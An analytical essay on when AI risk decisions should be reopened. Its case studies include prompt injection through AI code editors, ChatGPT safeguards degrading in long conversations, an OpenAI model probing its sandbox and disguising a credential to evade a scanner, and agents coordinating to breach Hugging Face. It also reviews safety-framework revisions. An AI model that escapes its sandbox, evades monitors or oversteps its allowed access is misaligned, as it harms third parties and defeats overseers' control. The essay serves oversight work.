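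The attacks worked in three steps. First, text hidden in a web page or project file gave the agent new instructions. The agent then wrote or changed a file, often without asking, because many of these products approve changes inside the project by default. Finally, an old editor feature acted on the file and sent private data to the attacker or ran the attacker's program. The feature worked as designed, much like the Google Maps keys that later gave access to Gemini.

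Marzouk said the makers "effectively ignore the base software" in their threat models and treat its features as safe because they have existed for years. Adding an agent is an obvious design change, so a rule based on design changes would have applied. Reviewers would still have missed the problem if they had examined only the agent, just as the aviation rule left out the 737's unchanged sensors.

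The first signal came from an outsider who had spent six months on the research, and it reached people who could act on it. The response for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was a security warning rather than a repair, so the user has to decide whether to accept the risk.

A newer model may be better at ignoring hidden instructions, but the makers don't have to rely on that. For each old feature, they can ask what an attacker who could write any file in the project would be able to do. If the feature is safe even then, it will be safe with the next model. If its safety depends on the model refusing, the makers have to check it again whenever the model changes.

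### Safeguards in long conversations

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond supportively to people in distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where parts of the safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

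The main change was in how people used ChatGPT. As it spread, more people turned to it for life advice and emotional support as well as search, coding and writing. A conversation could continue for weeks without any engineer changing the software.

Long conversations would be harder to protect even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a safeguard fails on one sensitive message in a thousand. The chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent in a conversation with 10 such messages and about 63 percent in one with 1,000. If the failure rate also rises as the conversation gets longer, as OpenAI described, a test with short conversations will underestimate the risk even more.

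OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time" but gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell when anyone with authority first knew. The public signal was a lawsuit against the company by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide in April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025, Ars Technica) reports that OpenAI's post followed news of the suit. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, but the statement about long conversations is OpenAI's own. The company had planned to publish more after its next major update but published this post early because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises.

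OpenAI then reopened the question in stages. It said it was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations and studying how to keep them working across several conversations. It said it was also adjusting the software that blocks harmful answers, which had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The technology news site The Decoder reported that a later update raised the share of suicide-related test answers that met OpenAI's standard from 77 to 91 percent. By OpenAI's figures, the updated model was more than 95 percent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes for cases where the danger emerges gradually.

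A rule that required a review for every new model would have applied in August 2025, when GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A reviewer who used only short conversations could have correctly approved the new model as an improvement and still missed the weakness in long conversations. A more direct rule would have required new tests when real conversations grew longer than the tested ones. If the longest test had 50 messages, the company could have required new tests once more than one real conversation in a thousand exceeded that length.

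### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model could work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use the model under monitoring, and how they saw failures that existing evaluations had missed.

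Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they run code. This made the sandbox safer than its restrictions alone would have made it. The new model often looked for a way around the limits instead.

In one task, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the task's public instructions called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential to look for other systems' private solutions, so the model disguised the credential.

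An invented example shows why a short test can miss this difference. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of finding a way out of the sandbox in each hour that it tries. The older model gives up after 15 minutes, while the newer one never gives up:

| Model | Chance of escape in a half-hour test | Chance of escape in a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 15 minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Keeps trying | 5.1% | 92% |

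In 20 half-hour tests, the older model would escape about 0.5 times on average and the newer one about once. Those results would be too similar to reliably tell the models apart, but the newer model would escape in most of its day-long tasks.

The signal reached people with the authority to act, and OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

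Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it could run, which may explain the rating, but it might not time out next time. The several weeks of renewed use, in which OpenAI saw no serious circumvention, are better evidence than the replay, which tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure they were built to catch.

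OpenAI already tested new models before staff used them, so it treated a new model as a reason for review. But the tests still reflected what earlier models did. The limited release exposed this gap while few people were using the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws.

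OpenAI ran this test with some safeguards switched off, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on the isolation of the test environment instead. That isolation had deliberate exceptions, since some research tasks had to install software or look things up. In the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the company explained that it had balanced security and usefulness according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". The report and its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

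| Date in 2026 | What happened or came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
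| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of a shared service | It took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Staff had closed the weaknesses they knew about | It resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | It did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to connect the agents with the breach | It stopped the active runs and blocked the evaluation |

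The alert on 27 June worked as a trigger should, and it reached people whose advice decided whether the run continued. Because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, the alert may have seemed harmless once staff had found its source. But finding the source did not show that the activity was staying within the test.

On 5 July the problem reached leaders who could stop the work, and the evaluations stayed off for about two days. When OpenAI resumed them, it in effect accepted the same risk again. That acceptance depended on the environment containing the agents and on the agents not working together to escape. Staff had repaired the environment, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. The model behind most of the later activity had also been in training while agents had this unintended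 access. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to that model.

By the time of the June alert, OpenAI had probably already paused the long-running model for getting around its sandbox, so another part of the company had relevant experience. This timing is inferred from OpenAI's statement on 20 July that staff had been using the model again for several weeks. Someone who knew about both cases would have had more reason to stop ExploitGym. Even after the breach, OpenAI at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later saw that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

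The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The delay was nearly eight weeks if counted from the observation in late May. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) criticised OpenAI for missing several chances to spot the activity. OpenAI's own two documents, published on the same day, differ slightly on this point. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have".

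Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the models' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the observation in May and the week before OpenAI connected its models with the breach. The explanation of why the early warning went no further therefore comes from OpenAI, which was still reviewing the question in August. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

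### Who has to justify continuing

OpenAI had an incident response plan before July, but its additions since then suggest that the plan lacked a list of model behaviours that staff must escalate and clear rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Outside rules may not have filled the gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, since OpenAI used that model only internally. The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November would not have been enough either, because the model never left the research stage.

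Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it reopened far more than one evaluation. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company also halted some other training. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI also now expects staff to have a good reason to let a run continue after a severe alert. Monitoring software now reads the models' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new procedure makes a severe alert a form of forced reopening.

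The procedure still depends on what counts as a false alarm. Someone who traced an alert to a hacking test might again conclude that nothing was wrong. OpenAI's planned list would make this less likely because it includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, whatever the task. OpenAI was also still working on a way to shut down evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

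OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since its researchers improved their detection of these behaviours after they knew what to look for. The estimate also assumes that the monitor would have been running. Before July, OpenAI monitored much of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these evaluations.

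### Whether a new model counts as a design change

OpenAI now ties one safeguard to capability. It requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the more capable Astra class, the requirement covers all tool use. A team that puts a stronger model into an unchanged environment therefore has to meet stricter conditions, even if nobody regards the new model as a design change.

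A general measure of capability can miss what made these models dangerous. OpenAI found that the main model was more likely to join the message board when it used more reasoning effort. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI offers in its products. A team could create a similar risk by letting an existing model work longer.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that an OpenAI model had solved. Adding a few impossible tasks to a test could greatly increase how often agents look for a way out, even though it would look like a small change.

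The software around the model can have an equally large effect. When OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and control software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. A safety result for the finished product is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a research environment.

No single trigger would have covered all four cases:

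| Case | A change to the surrounding software | A new model | Work or conversations longer than the safety tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editors | Yes, when makers added agents | Not necessarily | No |
| Long conversations | No | Only at the next upgrade | Yes |
| Long-running model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face incident | Only the repairs in July | Yes | Probably |

A "yes" in the table means only that a review would have taken place. The editor makers would also have had to examine their old features, and OpenAI would have had to run longer tests.

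The main argument against reviewing every new model is cost. Suppose a supplier updates its model 12 times a year and a full review costs a customer 20,000 dollars. Reviewing every update would cost 240,000 dollars a year. The customer could instead run a 2,000-dollar set of tests on each update and do a full review only when the results change noticeably. If that happened three times a year, the total would be 84,000 dollars. Testing first is better as long as the updates that the tests wrongly pass cause less harm each year than the 156,000 dollars saved.

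Shorter tests work only if they cover the conditions the team relied on when it accepted the risk. For an AI assistant that runs commands on a test machine, the decision record could read: "Covers tasks of up to one hour, with no internet access, using a model that stops when the sandbox blocks it." The team would then have to test whether a new model still stops. Before allowing eight-hour tasks, the team would have to reopen the decision, even if it kept the same model.

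The team could also count the assistant's attempts to get past a restriction, including failed ones. A failed attempt shows that the sandbox worked, but also that the model no longer stops when the sandbox blocks it. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent tried and failed to get online during a task that was impossible without internet access. This was more than two months before the breach at Hugging Face. Such attempts may be common in training, and most will probably lead to nothing, so a team that stopped work after each one might finish very little. The team could instead set a limit on how often they occur and review the risk acceptance when a new model exceeds it.

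## Whether reopening a decision tightens or loosens safety

When a team reopens a decision to accept a risk, as OpenAI did before restarting its hacking evaluations in July 2026, it also reopens the limits that made the risk acceptable. Each review lets the company add a missing safeguard, but managers can also use it to drop one that has become expensive.

### A limit that stops working

Suppose the online shop lets an AI agent pay suppliers and requires a person to approve every payment. At first the agent makes 20 payments a day. The approver needs two minutes to check each invoice, so the work takes her 40 minutes a day. Two years later the agent makes 1,200 payments a day. In eight hours she can check 240 of them, and she approves the other 960 without reading them.

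The shop could instead require approval only for payments over 500 dollars or to new suppliers. If there are 150 of these a day and they account for 90 percent of the money at risk, the approver could check them all and protect that 90 percent, compared with about 20 percent if she checks 240 payments at random. The new rule looks looser because it requires fewer approvals, but it protects the shop better.

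That comparison favours the new rule because its baseline is a limit that had already stopped working. When the shop adopted the limit, the approver checked everything. The shop could restore that protection by hiring four more approvers or by capping the agent at 240 payments a day. A manager who wants suppliers paid quickly has a reason to leave the cap out of the proposal.

### The case for and against binding commitments

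AI companies make similar choices in their safety frameworks, which state the safeguards they will require as models become more capable. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was designed as a set of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further if a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

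Such a commitment is useful because it is hard to change. Managers make it before they know what keeping it will require, and other people then rely on it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, though Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time.

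*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), the post that started that discussion, makes the opposite case. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, and that otherwise it makes it harder to do the right thing. He worries that Anthropic's push to meet its own security standard concentrated on a few measures against model theft rather than many small, dull improvements to general security.

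Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered requirements he believed the company could not meet without pausing, perhaps for years.

### What the revisions changed

OpenAI wrote the first version of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Two outside assessments are useful for comparing the companies' revisions: *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog AI Lab Watch.

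| Revision | Tightened | Loosened | Company's reason | Outside criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Longer interval between tests, fewer fixed test methods, and a broader exception for competitors' behaviour | Rushed tests were worse, and fixed methods went out of date | The exception left all commitments conditional in principle |
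| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, and a promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards | No implied promise to pause, and stronger future security became a recommendation for the whole industry | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers in front | Anthropic broke promises people relied on, and other companies may follow |
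| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Safeguards against misaligned models in internal use | Independent audits only when OpenAI thinks them warranted, and a new exception for competitors' behaviour | Models were becoming more capable and releases more frequent | The required level of safety was too vague to constrain OpenAI |
| OpenAI rewrite, announced August 2026 | Mandatory monitoring of the most capable training runs | Not settled when OpenAI announced the rewrite | The framework predated models that could hack on their own | Emergency safeguards might not become permanent |

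Some of the loosening had outside support. AI Lab Watch agreed with OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. Williams and Freund disliked the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment but were more positive about version 3.0 as a whole, because they preferred an honest policy to promises the company would not keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its plans for stronger ones.

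People at Anthropic gave different reasons for the rewrite. Karnofsky says it was mainly meant to correct design flaws. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Commercial and competitive pressure was therefore one of the company's stated reasons.

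### Intervals and definitions

The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. In a 2024 compliance review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late. The next version extended the interval to six months, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. Anthropic said the short interval had made teams choose frequent tests over thorough ones. That may be true, but the company also extended the interval after missing the shorter deadline.

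Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a public risk report every three to six months. The report covers all public models, and internal models that pose significantly more risk than those already covered. A new model doesn't automatically require a full report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Comparing a three-month interval with a six-month one would leave out these additional analyses.

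A company can also loosen a requirement by changing who or what it covers. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who might steal the model. It first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model that same month.

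The threshold for automated AI research changed three times in under five months. Version 3.0 replaced two older thresholds with a single threshold, which required AI to compress two years of past progress into one year. Version 3.1, in April 2026, specified that AI capabilities had to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.4 added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

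Suppose AI tools double what researchers get done, but capabilities improve only 40 percent faster. A reader of version 3.0 might have thought this met the threshold, but version 3.1 rules that out. Now suppose the pace of progress would have halved because other sources of improvement were running out, but AI kept it steady. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but this would not count under version 3.4. Anthropic's purpose, to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, was reasonable. Still, both clarifications ruled out readings under which the company would have reached the threshold sooner.

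### When a company reaches its own threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had earlier defined its highest research threshold the way version 3.0 defines this one. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point, the requirement he thought could mean years of pausing.

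The consequences in Version 3.4 are much milder. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the results with outside review. It recommends stronger protections for the industry, including security against the most capable attackers, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

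The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument that a company will admit more when admitting it has milder consequences. But it is weak evidence for that argument, because models had improved since February, when Anthropic judged under the old policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower research threshold, and because a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such things.

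Anthropic then slowed down without a rule that clearly required it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that included alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted this. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. This delay may not meet those conditions, since six weeks may not count as extended and the company's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The delay shows that a flexible policy leaves room for caution, but Anthropic can end the delay when it likes, and nobody could have predicted it from the policy.

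OpenAI's experience gives some support to fixed limits. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that if a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Sixteen months later, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company paused some training for two weeks, which Forlini reports was its first such pause over safety concerns.

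The pause doesn't clearly show that the rule worked, because Hugging Face's systems had been breached less than a month earlier. The framework was also missing its most important part. AI Lab Watch pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not decided what safeguards the Critical level would require. OpenAI therefore had to write the conditions for resuming during the pause.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitoring OpenAI now requires adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

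### Adjusting to a competitor

OpenAI's 2025 framework also says the company may reduce its safeguards against a high-risk capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

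The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can use the other system. Suppose company A blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, and company B releases an equally capable model that blocks 60 percent. Under a similar provision, A could drop to 65 percent. But B's model may be more expensive, unavailable in some countries or easier for the police to monitor, so some people who would have failed with A's old safeguards might now succeed. A third company with the same provision could also drop to 65 percent by comparing itself with B, so the least careful developer would set the level for everyone else.

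AI Lab Watch nevertheless welcomed the provision, partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. It doubted that OpenAI would keep its promise to remain safer than the competitor.

Anthropic's policy had a similar exception. The first version limited it to extreme emergencies, and version 2.0 broadened it to cover a competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.4 also has a provision that can tighten safeguards. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. In the example, B would try to catch up with A's 99 percent. However, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic now starts from fewer commitments of its own. Its strongest safeguards therefore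 depend more on what others do.

### Requiring more evidence in one direction

The US nuclear backfitting rule, 10 CFR 50.109, makes it harder for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to add requirements. A backfit is a change that the NRC imposes on an existing plant because of a new or reinterpreted rule. Under the 1988 version, the NRC must normally show that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. This test doesn't apply if the plant needs the change to provide adequate protection or to comply with existing rules. The backfitting rule protects operators who built an expensive plant to the standards of the time, and it stops the NRC from continually requiring small improvements.

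A safety team could adopt the opposite rule, under which anyone can tighten a limit on a reasonable concern but must produce strong evidence to loosen it. The two rules would treat proposals about the shop's payment agent very differently:

| Proposal | Under a rule like the nuclear one | Under a rule that is stricter about loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second approver for payments over 5,000 dollars | The safety team must show a substantial benefit that justifies the cost | The shop can start tomorrow |
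| Drop approval for small payments to known suppliers | The rule doesn't apply, so the shop uses its ordinary process | The payments team must first show that the agent handles them safely |

For the second proposal, the shop might ask for 95 percent confidence that fewer than one small payment in 1,000 is wrong. That requires checking about 3,000 randomly chosen payments and finding no errors, because an agent that got one in 1,000 wrong would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. The approver can check 240 a day, so the trial would take 12.5 working days. During the trial she would still approve most payments unread, which the shop could avoid by capping the number of payments.

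A company might want both rules because adding an approval step costs more than keeping one. Suppose the step costs $30,000 a year, and an unsafe agent running without it would lose the company $600,000 a year. Keeping the step is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is unsafe is above 5 percent. If the company has no approval step, adding one to the running system costs another $150,000, which brings the first-year cost to $180,000. On a one-year view, the company should add it only if the chance is above 30 percent. Between 5 and 30 percent, the company should keep an existing step but not add a new one.

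A nuclear plant changes slowly enough for its regulator to gather evidence before adding a requirement, but developers of AI models may not have that time. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping someone make a biological weapon was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A strict backfitting test would probably have blocked the protections throughout that period.

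Neither company applies a general rule of this kind to its framework. OpenAI attaches conditions to loosening in response to a competitor. Anthropic says it will try not to make its published goals less ambitious merely because it can't achieve them. If it relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. But Anthropic uses the same procedure whether it is tightening or loosening the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust.

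In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. A law would also bind competitors, which would address Anthropic's main reason for giving up its own pause commitment. A company would find a legal limit harder to relax than one it set itself, though legislators can write bad limits too.

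### What the record says about safety

The revision history is good evidence of what the companies promised and when they changed those promises, but weaker evidence of what they did. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI ignored its 2023 promise of independent audits and didn't test specially trained versions of its models, though it had said it would. If so, removing the audit promise in 2025 made the framework weaker without making OpenAI's practice any less safe.

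Commitments can change behaviour, though. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons without something like the old policy, because the work needed many departments to cooperate. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. Nonbinding goals may work too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward programme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 2027, and reported that it finished in October 2026. In both cases the evidence comes from people at the company, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

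The frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, which are too rare to show which version works better. Even after three years without one, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the average rate would still be about one a year. Counting the changes doesn't help either, because dropping a pause commitment may matter more than ten improvements to reporting.

The timing of the changes is also ambiguous. Anthropic loosened its test interval after missing it, narrowed its security standard in the month it first applied that standard, and dropped its pause commitment when its leaders thought they might reach the hardest thresholds within two years. We would expect this timing if commercial pressure were weakening the commitments, but also if the rules were badly designed, because people discover a rule's flaws when they first try to follow it. Internal records could help separate the two explanations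 by showing whether staff had criticised a limit before they learned that the company was likely to miss it.
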